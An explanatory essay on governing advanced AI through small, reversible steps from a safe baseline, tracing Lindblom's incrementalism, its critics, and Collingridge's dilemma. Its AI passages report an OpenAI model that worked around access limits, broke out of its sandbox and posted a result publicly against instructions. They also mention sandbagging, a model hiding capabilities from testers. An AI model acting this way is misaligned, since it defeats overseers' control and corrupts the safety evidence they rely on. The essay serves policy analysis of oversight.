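# Governing advanced AI by small, reversible steps from a safe baseline

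## What does it mean to leave a safe baseline in small, reversible steps?

Governing advanced AI by small, reversible steps is a strategy for introducing a technology whose effects nobody can fully predict. A developer or government starts from an arrangement it believes to be acceptably safe, changes it a little and looks at what happens. It goes further only if the result is good and it could still return to the earlier arrangement. Advanced AI means, roughly, the most capable current general-purpose systems. These are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the agents that use those models to carry out tasks with software tools.

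The idea is older than AI. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended a version of it for public policy, called incrementalism, and AI developers now describe much of their practice in similar terms. In its statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI rejects working backward from hypothetical end states and describes itself as "taking incremental steps, while measuring and testing continuously".

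The strategy has five parts. The baseline is the configuration of systems, uses and safeguards that people believe is acceptably safe and measure changes against. A step is one bounded change to the current configuration, such as a stronger model, a new permission, more users or a different rule. Feedback is whatever the people in charge learn from the step through tests, monitoring, complaints or accidents. A gate is a condition that must hold before anyone takes the next step. A way back is a means of undoing the step in time and without unacceptable losses. Without a gate, the strategy is an ordinary gradual rollout, which reaches full scale whatever happens along the way. If people can't undo the steps, each one is a commitment, and feedback can only reveal harm that they can't reverse.

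A gate also needs a rule about who has to prove what. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the company's statement tips it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That makes release the default, whereas the strict form of the strategy keeps the gate shut until someone has produced evidence of a good result. The two rules lead to different decisions when there is little evidence, which is usually the case for a new model.

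### An agent that edits files

An AI agent that works on a company's files might at first be allowed only to read them and suggest changes. Later it might be allowed to change a file once a person has approved the edit, and later still to edit files in one folder without approval. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), a proposal for agents that test and release software, describes similar stages, with a numerical threshold for moving to each one. The table uses those numbers.

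| Stage | What the agent may do | Gate to the next stage | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Open files and suggest changes | 85% of suggestions correct, over 30 decisions | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| Edit with approval | Change a file after a person agrees | Reviewer agrees with 90% of proposed edits, over 50 actions | A harmful edit, or a falling rate of agreement |
| Edit alone | Change files in one folder without asking | 95% success and no broken rule, over 100 deployments, before any wider permission | A broken rule, or worse results after a model upgrade |

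Samples of this size cannot reliably reveal rare faults. An agent with an independent 1 percent chance of breaking a rule in each deployment would still complete a hundred deployments without a violation about 37 percent of the time. That hardly matters if the violation is a misnamed file, but granting a permission that could let the agent delete a customer database would require many more trials or a different kind of evidence. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which covers AI-run laboratories, calls for a record of successful operations, typically hundreds, before a comparable step.

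Another weakness of the middle gate is that it measures the reviewer as much as the agent. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a real version of the ladder. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a mode where the agent reads freely but asks before most edits, one where it edits files without asking, and an "auto" mode where a second model checks its actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see, which already clears a 90 percent gate.

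Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which each coding session contained one request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. So an agent could get its fifty approvals from people who had stopped reading what they approved. A better gate would plant some bad edits among the real ones, much as the experiment did, and count how many the reviewer catches.

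The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker support for the change, because people may have chosen the mode to suit the task. Many users had already stopped approving each action without waiting for evidence. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with about 5 percent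 for new users, so they had partly replaced approving actions beforehand with intervening afterwards.

Withdrawing a permission is the easy part of reversing a step. A Claude Code user can change modes with a keystroke, and auto mode switches to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for teams of coding agents, would automatically demote an agent when repeated tests or evidence from live use push a measure past its limit, for instance after a model upgrade. Under the *Safe-SDL* scheme, an incident also leads to demotion, and the system can move back up only after people have found the cause and verified the repair.

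Undoing what the agent did is harder. Claude Code saves a snapshot of the files before each user request, and the user can return to it. But Anthropic warns that rewinding does not undo changes the agent made to files through shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), or most edits by helper agents. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that when an agent has modified itself, restoring its old configuration still leaves any irreversible effects outside the system in place.

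*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI met this difficulty with a model for very long tasks. The company first put the model into limited, monitored use among its own staff. The model did things that earlier tests had not revealed, including working around limits on its access to the outside world. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can stop it. It then replayed some of the earlier situations and restored limited access. This case includes all five parts of the strategy, and the pause worked. However, the model had also posted a research result on a public site against its instructions. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record entries in a public competition cite it. The leak seems to have done no harm,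 but if the information had been dangerous, the pause would have come too late.

### Small in which direction?

A step can change how capable developers' models are, how widely and freely people use them, or what the law requires. Its size in one of these respects is a poor guide to its size in another.

Operators sometimes deliberately restrict how an AI is used even as its capability grows. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an engineering assistant that could act alone but that its operators allow only to advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. But keeping permissions fixed does not keep risk fixed. In OpenAI's case, earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they ran. The new model kept trying for an hour and found a way out, so its persistence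 gave it wider access even though nobody had relaxed the rules. Use can also expand suddenly without any change to the model, because a new default setting reaches every customer who never opens the settings menu.

A law's reach can even grow by a large step without any change to its wording. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and it places extra duties on the developer of such a model. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the accompanying Code of Practice assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under those duties. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they warned that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. The chapter has developers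 run lighter tests at trigger points. Developers may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power a model gets while running, or what it has the means to do, and a step can be larger than it looks in any of these respects.

### Safe compared with what?

"Safe baseline" can mean a world without advanced AI, the last model that passed its tests, or whatever is on the market today. Suppose, with invented figures, that some risk is 10 without advanced AI, 14 with a company's last tested model, 20 with the riskiest product on sale, and 18 with the company's new model. The risk with the new model is 80 percent higher than in a world without advanced AI, which is a reason for strong safeguards or no release. It is 29 percent higher than with the last tested model, so the natural response is to examine what has changed. It is lower than with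 the riskiest product on sale, so by that baseline the company may go ahead.

Developers often assess marginal risk, the difference a model makes to risk relative to some baseline. That baseline may be a world in which a dangerous user has no AI model, or has the models of an earlier year, but some companies have recently begun to use their competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer has a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase. This makes some sense, because a costly safeguard on one model achieves little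 if a dangerous user can turn to another. But some harms grow with the number of users, and a company can rarely be sure how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Under the EU's Code, the last tested model can serve as a baseline for the next. A developer may skip independent external evaluation if it can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The comparison rests on benchmark results and features such as the model's architecture. Outsiders seldom know those features in enough detail, so developers will mostly compare a new model with their own earlier one. This saves effort on near copies,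 but a mistake in the first approval passes to the next model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers are also inconsistent about stating which baseline they use.

Part of the difficulty is that a baseline is both a standard for comparison and a state to return to. A world without advanced AI is a good standard for judging total risk, but nobody can return to it because people already have copies of models they can run on their own machines. A company can return to its last tested model, at least within its own products, but no single company can reverse how the market has changed since then.

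### The rivals, and what small steps depend on

Comprehensive planning, also called synoptic planning, fixes the goals first, surveys all the important options and their consequences, and chooses the best. It appeals most to people who expect catastrophe by default. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* is a collection of separate measures, but it acknowledges that many people see no hope without something more like a "plan". Waiting for information means putting off an irreversible decision because new knowledge may change it. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value. *Radical Optionality* proposes an active form of waiting, in which governments gather information and build their capacity to regulate without creating significant barriers to innovation. A halt stops dangerous development altogether, ideally by international agreement, and makes most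 sense if mistakes might become impossible to correct after one of the next steps. The case for unrestricted release is that the benefits arrive soonest and a large, varied public will find faults that a small trial misses.

Against these rivals, the case for small steps depends on four conditions:

1. The baseline is safe.
2. Harm grows smoothly with the size of the step.
3. Feedback is true and arrives in time.
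4. People can undo the step.

A familiar baseline can be unsafe because it may contain a fault that nobody has triggered yet. Going back to it would then restore the fault.

Harm changes smoothly if there is a known number L such that a step of length d never adds more than L × d to the harm. Someone who can tolerate an extra harm of m can then safely take any step shorter than m/L. If harm jumps at a hidden point, no such number exists, and ten good results don't guarantee an eleventh. OpenAI's case for learning from each released model rests on the view that AI progress is continuous, though the company adds that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Even if capability rises smoothly, harm can jump, because a slight gain in skill can make an attack succeed where it used to fail.

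Feedback can be false because the system under test misleads its testers. For example, a model might conceal dangerous capabilities, which is known as sandbagging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists this among the reasons why learning from accidents, as older industries did, may be inadequate for AI. Accurate feedback can also arrive too late. The relevant measure is the correction time, which runs from the start of a harm until a remedy takes effect and so includes detection, decision and execution. If harms take a year to surface and a developer takes a new step every month, the developer passes each gate without the evidence it was meant to collect.

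Developers disagree on how fully they should be prepared to reverse a step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some of their safety frameworks include deleting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while others provide only for a pause in development. After a pause, someone could still steal the weights or run the model again. Deleting the weights removes that danger, except for copies already outside the developer's control.

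## Why did Lindblom prefer small steps to comprehensive plans, and what did his critics say?

The classic argument for small steps is about ordinary government offices, and much of it is an argument against comprehensive planning. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) compared two ways for an official to make policy. The "root" method is comprehensive planning, in which the official goes back to fundamentals every time, while the "branch" method builds on the policy already in force. Lindblom formally called the branch method successive limited comparisons, but most later writers called it incrementalism.

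Lindblom's example is an official who has to deal with inflation. Using the root method, the official ranks every related value by importance, such as full employment, reasonable profits, the protection of small savings and the prevention of a stock market crash, and finds out how much of each value people would trade for how much of another. The official then lists all possible policies, from abolishing markets to abolishing public controls. With the help of price theory, the official works out the consequences of each policy and picks the one that yields the most value overall.

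An official who uses the branch method sets a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and perhaps qualifies it with one or two others, such as employment. The official disregards most other values, compares the few policies that come to mind, most of them familiar from earlier disputes, and predicts their effects from experience with similar measures. The chosen policy will only partly work, so the official expects to repeat the process.

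University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching page, lists the five contrasts that Lindblom drew between the methods. In simpler words they are:

| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Settle them before studying policies | Work them out while comparing policies |
| Means and ends | Choose the ends, then look for means | Choose both together |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the stated ends | Analysts agree on it, perhaps for different reasons |
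| Scope | Every important factor | A few options, with many outcomes and values left out |
| Theory | Heavy use | Little use, because past steps serve as the guide |

### Leaving things out on purpose

In the section of his article titled *Successive Limited Comparisons (Branch)*, Lindblom allows that the root method, or comprehensive planning, may be best as a blueprint. But he says that nobody can follow it on complex questions, so administrators have to use the branch method of small steps.

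Lindblom preferred small steps mainly because no one can know everything a policy will affect. In *Non-Comprehensive Analysis (4b)*, he gives the example of the soil bank, an American programme that paid farmers to take land out of production. Changing farm incomes might affect how many people move to cities, which might loosen family ties, which might eventually require changes to social security and then to taxes. The programme would also affect crop prices abroad and therefore foreign relations, including the rivalry with the Soviet Union. No official can trace all these effects, so a planner who aims for completeness will also leave things out, but by accident and with no principle for choosing what to omit.

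An official who considers only policies close to the current one can ignore the effects they have in common. If the current policy has fifty important effects and a proposed change would alter two of them, the official needs to study only those two. This greatly reduces the work and directs attention to the matters on which the official has the most experience.

Studying only what a small step changes is enough only if the effects shared with the existing policy stay the same. Suppose an AI agent may read a company's confidential files but can't communicate with anyone outside. Giving it permission to send email looks like a small addition, but it makes the existing permission to read files more dangerous, because the agent could now send the files to a stranger. Someone who checked only whether the agent writes acceptable emails would miss this danger.

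Lindblom's second reason is that people often don't know how they would trade one value against another until they face a particular choice. They can't say, for example, how much employment they would give up for stable prices, and their answer will be different at 3 percent unemployment than at 10 percent. He imagined two policies that do equally well on most objectives, but one offers a little more of one good and the other a little more of another. An official choosing between them only has to decide whether that trade is worthwhile. A general ranking of the two goods would be harder to produce and wouldn't settle the question.

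### Agreement and watchdogs

Under the root method, officials judge a policy by how well it serves their objectives, so they have no test of a good policy if they disagree about those objectives. Under the branch method, the test is whether they agree on the policy itself, and they can do this without agreeing on objectives. Lindblom cites a suggestion that liberals in Congress backed the extension of old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare, while conservatives backed it to weaken union demands for private pensions. He answered the complaint that agreement is a poor substitute for testing a policy against its objectives by arguing that objectives, too, have no validity except that people agree on them.

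That is a good answer when the dispute is about values, and it is useful in AI policy. Someone who fears that AI systems will escape human control and someone who worries about consumer fraud can both support a duty to report serious incidents. But whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a question of fact. A committee can agree unanimously on the answer and be wrong, so agreement can't be the test for whether to take a dangerous step.

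Lindblom relied on other people to catch what an official had missed. In his view, each value that one agency neglects is a major concern of another, which acts as that value's watchdog. The watchdog can repair damage that other agencies have done, or anticipate it and prevent it. He pointed out that no part of the American government had an overall policy on the distribution of income, yet farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and many others produced one by adjusting to each other. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, a study of the federal budget, he described similar fragmentation in Congress, where the committees that authorised programmes worked largely apart from those that provided the money. Small steps help the watchdogs because they are easier to foresee and their harm is easier to correct.

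Lindblom admitted that some interests have weak watchdogs, and that an agency might destroy something valuable before its watchdog could act or despite the watchdog's efforts. He thought any form of organisation risked losing important values. That is true, but the size of the risk depends on how quickly harm is corrected. A watchdog that takes two years to win a case offers very little protection against a harm that spreads in a week.

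Lindblom's confidence in the watchdogs seems to have declined. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, a review of the theory by the policy scholar Leslie Pal half a century later, he came to suggest that elites and the capitalist system dominated decisions. By 1990 he was arguing that elites, mainly in business, benefit from a "patterned impairment" of ordinary people's thinking. If he was right, the watchdogs who are supposed to notice a mistake may have learned to see it the same way as the people who made it.

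The 1959 article comes closest to a theory of safety in its argument about error. Lindblom argued that a sensible policy-maker expects a policy to achieve only part of what it should and to have some unwelcome effects. Moving in small steps lets the policy-maker draw on knowledge of earlier steps, avoid leaps that would require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, check each prediction before making the next, and often remedy a mistake fairly quickly. Lindblom thought such remedies were usually possible, but he did not make them a condition for taking a step. His method therefore lacks the kind of safeguard a cautious AI developer would need, and it can proceed from a dangerous starting point as easily as from a safe one. The University of Utah page recommends additions that bring the method closer to meeting that need, including planned reviews, measures of success and a preference for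 steps that keep future options open.

Lindblom acknowledged other defects in the article's closing section, *Successive Comparison as a System*. He wrote that the method has no built-in safeguard for all the relevant values, and that officials may miss an excellent policy simply because no earlier decision suggested it. Under both this method and sophisticated versions of the root method, he expected that policies "will continue to be as foolish as they are wise". One of his remedies was for agencies to hire people who had learned their trade in a different chain of policies. For an AI developer, that might mean reviewers from aviation or medicine, who would not take the industry's existing habits as their starting point.

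### Popper's argument from learning

The philosopher Karl Popper had already defended a similar approach, "piecemeal social engineering", in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He opposed the "utopian" engineer, who sets out to build a whole society from a blueprint. Popper accepted that such a person might mean well, but objected that nobody can learn from an experiment of that size. If a government changes schools, farms, courts and prices in the same year and the harvest fails, it cannot tell which change was responsible. A reformer who changes one institution can compare the result with what they expected and correct any mistake while it is still small.

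He also argued that large plans need strong central power to carry them out, and that people with such power tend to silence complaints, which are the main evidence that something has gone wrong. He thought people could agree more easily on fighting a specific evil, such as hunger or disease, than on an ideal society.

Popper's version of piecemeal reform is better than Lindblom's for judging whether a technology is dangerous, because Popper's reformer has to state an expectation and then see whether it fails, while Lindblom's official needs only the consent of other officials. Popper's version also depends less on the size of the reform. He allowed that a piecemeal engineer could take on a large one, and thought that caution and readiness for surprises mattered more than scale.

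### Small changes and narrow analysis

*Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom's reply to his critics, separated two ideas that much of the argument over his article had confused. Incremental politics means changing policy by small amounts, while incremental analysis means studying only a few options close to the present policy. A person can accept either one and reject the other. For example, a government might commission a study of a wide range of AI policies, including a complete halt, and then choose a modest reporting rule. After a disaster, a legislature might pass a sweeping law after considering only one draft.

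Lindblom defended incremental politics partly on grounds of speed, arguing that a quick succession of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a major reform that comes once in a generation, because small changes provoke less resistance. He blamed some of the slowness of American reform on institutions that let many people block even a modest measure, an obstacle that would hamper a bold reformer even more.

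This answers the objection that small steps amount to standing still, but it should worry anyone who values small steps for their caution. A developer that increases some dangerous ability of its models by 5 percent a month will have increased it by about 80 percent after a year.

Lindblom conceded more about analysis. He distinguished simple comparison of nearby options from a fuller set of techniques that he called disjointed incrementalism. These include focusing more on ills to remedy than on positive goals, running a series of trials and revising them, and dividing the analysis among many participants. He put both under a wider heading, strategic analysis, which covers any deliberate method for simplifying a problem too large to solve completely. He continued to reject the ideal of completeness. Thinking hard about distant possibilities is compatible with this position, provided nobody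 mistakes the result for a full survey.

### What if the starting point is bad?

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror made the earliest of the well-known objections in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He argued that small changes are adequate only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and if both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same over time. Where these conditions fail, he thought, Lindblom's article gives officials a respectable excuse for inertia.

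Lindblom's point about speed is a partial reply, because a series of small changes can add up to a large change from a bad policy. It doesn't help much with new problems, because the branch method bases its predictions on past experience with similar measures, and new problems lack that experience. AI passes Dror's test in some respects and fails it in others. Fraud carried out with a chatbot is still fraud, and the police and banks know a good deal about it. But nobody has comparable experience with large groups of AI agents that exchange messages and pursue a task for days.

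The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought incrementalism lacked direction. In *Mixed-Scanning* (1967) he pointed out that some decisions, such as a declaration of war, are fundamental, and that many small decisions only prepare for them or carry them out. He proposed combining small steps with broader planning, and used two cameras on a weather satellite to explain the idea. A wide-angle camera covers the whole sky without much detail, and a second camera zooms in on whatever seems to need attention. Similarly, a policy-maker would review the main options in outline from time to time and make small, detailed decisions in between.

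For AI, an occasional broad scan could catch a dangerous trend that comparing this month's model with last month's would miss. It is hard to decide how often to scan and what deserves a closer look, since a broad but shallow scan can miss something small and serious. The disagreement between Etzioni and Lindblom also narrowed over time. Pal observes that Lindblom came to see incremental and rational methods as supporting each other, and that if incrementalism is always a mixture of the two, little difference remains between his position and Etzioni's.

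### Undertakings that don't work by halves

Paul Schulman objected in *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975) that some projects produce nothing useful below a certain size. His main case was the American Moon programme, which needed a large commitment of money, industry and political support before it could begin to succeed. He also thought that such projects tend to decay if they stop growing.

The Apollo engineers nevertheless worked in steps. They flew rockets without crews, then sent astronauts into orbit around the Earth, then around the Moon, and only then attempted a landing. Congress had committed heavily to the goal, but the people running the programme could still hold back the next flight. A government could likewise commit at the outset to a well-funded AI inspectorate, which would let developers proceed one permission at a time.

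This reply doesn't apply to measures that work only if nearly everyone takes part. A halt on some dangerous kind of training achieves little if half of the capable developers carry on, and starting with one developer and adding others slowly may only harm those who join early. Advocates of a halt therefore have a serious reason to reject building the agreement itself in small steps.

### Can anyone learn from a trial without a theory?

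Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner attacked Lindblom's claim that a succession of comparisons can largely replace theory. In *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979), they argued that people need some theory to interpret even a small trial. Someone who changes a policy and sees no harm can't tell from the trial alone how long harm would take to appear, what else might have caused the result, or whether a larger change would have the same kind of effects.

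Suppose a company lets an AI agent edit one folder for a month and nothing goes wrong. This result supports widening the agent's permissions only if the relevant faults would show up within a month and the agent would behave the same way with access to more valuable files. Both assumptions are theories about the agent, even if the company never writes them down.

Lindblom could answer that he was objecting to grand theory, and that experienced officials have a practical understanding of their own field. Pal quotes Lindblom's 1953 book with Robert Dahl, in which they say that a successful policy-maker has good theory that is "inexplicit, inarticulate, and mostly unconscious". That is probably true of many good administrators, but by saying so Lindblom would concede Goodin and Waldner's main point. Other people also can't check a theory that its owner can't state. The official's record may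 be enough when the stakes are low, but where one mistake could do great harm, the people proposing a step should say in advance what result they expect and why it would justify going further.

### Can officials really take a small step back?

Lindblom's argument about error assumes that officials can usually reverse or repair what they did. Pal lists this among five assumptions behind the 1959 article and finds that work on path dependence has challenged it. Path dependence means that earlier choices make some later ones much harder. If a city opens a new road, businesses and homeowners will settle along it, and closing it ten years later will cost far more than it would have in the first month. The same can happen when companies build their products around something that an AI model is allowed to do. Each new permission may be small, and the developer may still be technically able to withdraw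 it, but more and more people would lose out if it did.

So the size of a step is only a rough guide to how reversible it is. David Collingridge, Joseph Morone, Edward Woodhouse and other writers on hazardous technologies accepted much of Lindblom's case but looked for ways to make mistakes less damaging and quicker to correct.

Pal also questions whether the limits of human reason lead to caution. Someone who doesn't understand a problem may take a small step, or a very large one to look decisive. Pal expects bold decisions when leaders have limited knowledge, want to appear in command, see the whole system as broken, face complicated risks and meet few institutional obstacles. A race between AI developers, or a public panic after an accident, could easily create most of these conditions. Institutions would then need to enforce small steps, because limited knowledge alone wouldn't make leaders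 cautious.

### Does the argument hold up when someone formalises it?

For decades the two sides argued mostly by example. In *A Model of Muddling Through*, Bendor (1995) built a formal model to find out which of Lindblom's claims follow from which assumptions. He examined the benefits of returning to the same problem repeatedly, having several decision-makers work on it, and searching only among options close to the present policy.

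Bendor found that repeated attempts and multiple decision-makers do help if different policy areas don't conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. To use invented numbers, if each independent attempt has a 30 percent chance of finding an improvement, five attempts have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one. But these benefits disappear under other realistic kinds of conflict. Suppose that each change by one agency gains it 2 points and loses a second agency 3, and that the second agency's changes have the same effect in reverse. Each change looks like an improvement to the agency making it, but after five changes each, both agencies are 5 points worse off. Working faster would only bring about these losses sooner. Lindblom's watchdogs would have to stop or reverse such changes, and their power to do that matters more than their number.

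Lindblom's claim about searching nearby options held up even less well. Bendor calls it Lindblom's best-known and most controversial claim, and he found it invalid in many plausible situations. Suppose a weak safety rule is worth 4 points, a slightly stricter one is worth 3 because it adds paperwork and catches little, and full independent inspection is worth 8. An official who compares the weak rule only with the slightly stricter one will keep the weak rule and never reach full inspection.

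This objection is stronger against small steps as a way to find the best policy than as a way to avoid disaster. Someone who stays at 4 has missed an opportunity but is no worse off than before. But if the present situation is dangerous or getting worse, refusing to consider distant options is itself a risk.

Ian Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, had earlier argued that the conditions under which the method loses its advantage are implicit in the logic of muddling through. He used those conditions to explain why some organisations in complex surroundings become relatively centralised and planned. His approach is useful because it treats planning as a response to particular circumstances.

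Lindblom's reliance on watchdogs works only when people can divide a problem so that each party can see and repair its own part. If a hundred companies use the same AI model and each sees one odd transaction, every one of them may reasonably dismiss it. Someone who could see all hundred transactions might recognise a single fault in the model. A central body that collects reports would therefore do better here than a hundred separate watchdogs, even if each company introduced the model in small steps.

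### Do governments actually move in small steps?

Lindblom both described and defended what officials do. The description is easier to test, and government budgets became the main evidence for it. According to Lowery's encyclopedia article *Incrementalism*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1964 that officials almost never review a budget as a whole, but start from last year's figures and focus on a narrow range of increases and decreases. He later argued that reforms which asked agencies to justify everything from scratch, such as President Carter's zero-based budgeting, were bound to fail.

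Critics found other explanations for the pattern and exceptions to it. According to Lowery, John Wanat showed that mandatory increases could account for Wildavsky's results, and John Gist found much larger changes at lower levels of the budget. William Berry counted at least twelve meanings of "incrementalism" in the research and recommended dropping the word. Researchers also disagreed about the size of an increment. In *On Change*, Dempster and Wildavsky defined incremental budgeting as regular annual change and denied that an increment has any "magic size". By that definition, a budget that grows by 15 percent every year is incremental, even though it doubles in about five years.

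The most damaging evidence came from the distribution of budget changes. If budgets moved only through many small, independent adjustments, the yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve, with very large ones almost absent. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) compared simulations with actual budgets and found that this incremental model did not fit. The model that did fit assumes that governments process information disproportionately, ignoring most signals for long periods and then overreacting to a few, so that budgets usually change little but occasionally change sharply.

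Lindblom's advice may still be good even if governments fail to follow it, but these findings cast doubt on any plan that assumes a government will keep making small corrections as evidence about AI arrives. The budget record suggests that it may do very little for years and then act abruptly after an accident. A gate with a fixed date or a stated threshold is one way to make officials look at the evidence before that happens.

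By 2015, more than 40 anthologies had reprinted Lindblom's article. That year, Bendor judged in *Incrementalism* that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning had become stronger since 1959, because researchers had learned more about the limits of individual reasoning and about how conflicting preferences affect policy. He wrote that incrementalism had almost disappeared as a complete strategy for making decisions, but that its main components (local search, repeated adaptation and the use of many minds) were flourishing in fields such as computer science, often combined with the kind of optimisation that Lindblom associated with the root method.

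AI models are themselves trained in small steps. A training program adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time, each time in a direction that should reduce the model's errors. This works well partly because the program can measure the error at every step, and because the developer can throw away a bad run and restart from a saved copy. A government that changes a policy, or a company that releases a model to the public, rarely has either advantage.

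## What must be added to trial and error when an error could be catastrophic?

Trial and error works only if people survive the error and notice it. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), two political scientists who had worked for Lindblom at Yale, studied technologies whose errors people might neither survive nor notice. *Averting Catastrophe* examines how the United States had regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, gene splicing, and threats to the ozone layer and the climate. They began by assuming that regulators had done badly, and were surprised by how sensible the regulation was.

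They gave four reasons to expect trial and error to do badly here. A trial may expose everyone at once, as when a gas that thins the ozone layer spreads around the planet. The damage may be permanent or nearly so. A polluted aquifer, for example, can take centuries to renew itself. Feedback may also be very slow. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and the evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. There may also be too many trials to watch. American companies were selling more than 60,000 chemicals, and scientists had adequately tested only about 2,000 of them for cancer.

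Houseflies in Sweden were resistant to DDT by 1946, two years after farmers and householders there began to use it, so people soon knew where it was failing to kill insects. They took far longer to find out what it was doing to birds and fish. Similarly, farmers who used the earlier arsenic sprays saw better harvests at once, but by the 1920s the soil in some orchards held more than forty times the natural amount of arsenic, and young trees struggled to grow in it. Regulators who expanded use whenever the first results were good would have approved both chemicals. If the use of a chemical doubles every five years, people will be using 32 times as much of it by the time they have evidence of its effects over 25 years.

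Morone and Woodhouse thought that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they had expected. Beekeepers complained that sprays were killing their bees, entomologists confirmed it with simple tests, and by the 1890s advisers were telling farmers to wait until their trees had finished blossoming before spraying. Long delays slowed this learning but didn't prevent it, partly because nature proved resilient. They concluded that ordinary trial and error suits problems such as routine budgeting, where mistakes are bearable and clear feedback comes fairly soon, while other problems need some preparation for mistakes.

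### Preparing for the mistake

Morone and Woodhouse found five strategies in American regulation, though no agency used all of them fully. The most basic is to protect people against the worst outcome before the trial begins. Regulators can ban an activity, limit its scale, contain its effects, stop an error from growing into an accident, or soften the consequences. Early nuclear regulators relied on a strong building around the reactor, which was supposed to hold the radiation in even if the core melted. After 1966, reactors were so much larger that regulators could no longer count on this protection, even though nobody had repealed it. They concentrated instead on preventing the core from melting, which is harder because it means foreseeing every route to an accident.

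A second strategy, caution, determines how strong the protection should be. Cautious regulators plan for the worst plausible accident and expect the people who want to go ahead with an activity to show that it is safe enough. Testing then reduces the uncertainty before anyone gets hurt. In July 1985, for example, engineers in Idaho deliberately let a small reactor lose its coolant to find out what it would release. Nobody can test everything, so regulators also set priorities. Each year, for instance, a federal committee picked a few chemicals that most needed study. The remaining strategy is to learn from experience. Regulators had always done this, but mostly by waiting for errors to appear. Morone and Woodhouse wanted them to decide in advance how they would find out about an error and who would respond.

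Regulators who combine these strategies start with strict precautions, test and monitor, and then loosen or tighten the precautions based on what they learn. This sequence provides much of the safeguard that Lindblom's method lacked. His officials can follow a strategy without knowing it, but regulators of a dangerous technology have to create the conditions for learning deliberately.

In a 1993 essay on the future of incrementalism, Woodhouse and David Collingridge called this improved method "intelligent trial and error". They presented it as a supplement to disjointed incrementalism, Lindblom's fuller set of techniques. People still proceed by trial and correction, but they also take precautions that keep mistakes bearable, choose options they can change later, and look for faults before experience reveals them.

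The US Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes in 1974, despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. Workers at the Texas factory that made it then developed severe nervous disorders. The agency quickly corrected its error by withdrawing approval, but it learned little from the workers' illnesses that it didn't already know.

### Collingridge's dilemma

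Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". This path dependence also makes small policy steps hard to undo.

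Someone could try to escape the dilemma by predicting harms earlier or by making late changes cheaper. Collingridge focused mostly on the second approach because, like Popper, he thought error was unavoidable. He advised choosing technologies whose faults people can discover quickly and correct at low cost, and keeping several alternatives available. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

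In an invented example, one large power station costs 100, and ten small ones that do the same job cost 11 each. If the design is sound, the small stations cost 10 more in total. If it has a serious fault that shows up in the first station, the builder of small stations has lost 11 instead of 100. The small stations have the lower expected cost if the chance of such a fault is above about 10 percent. Collingridge distrusted such calculations because people seldom know the probabilities for a new technology, and he saw this as another reason to keep the cost of mistakes low.

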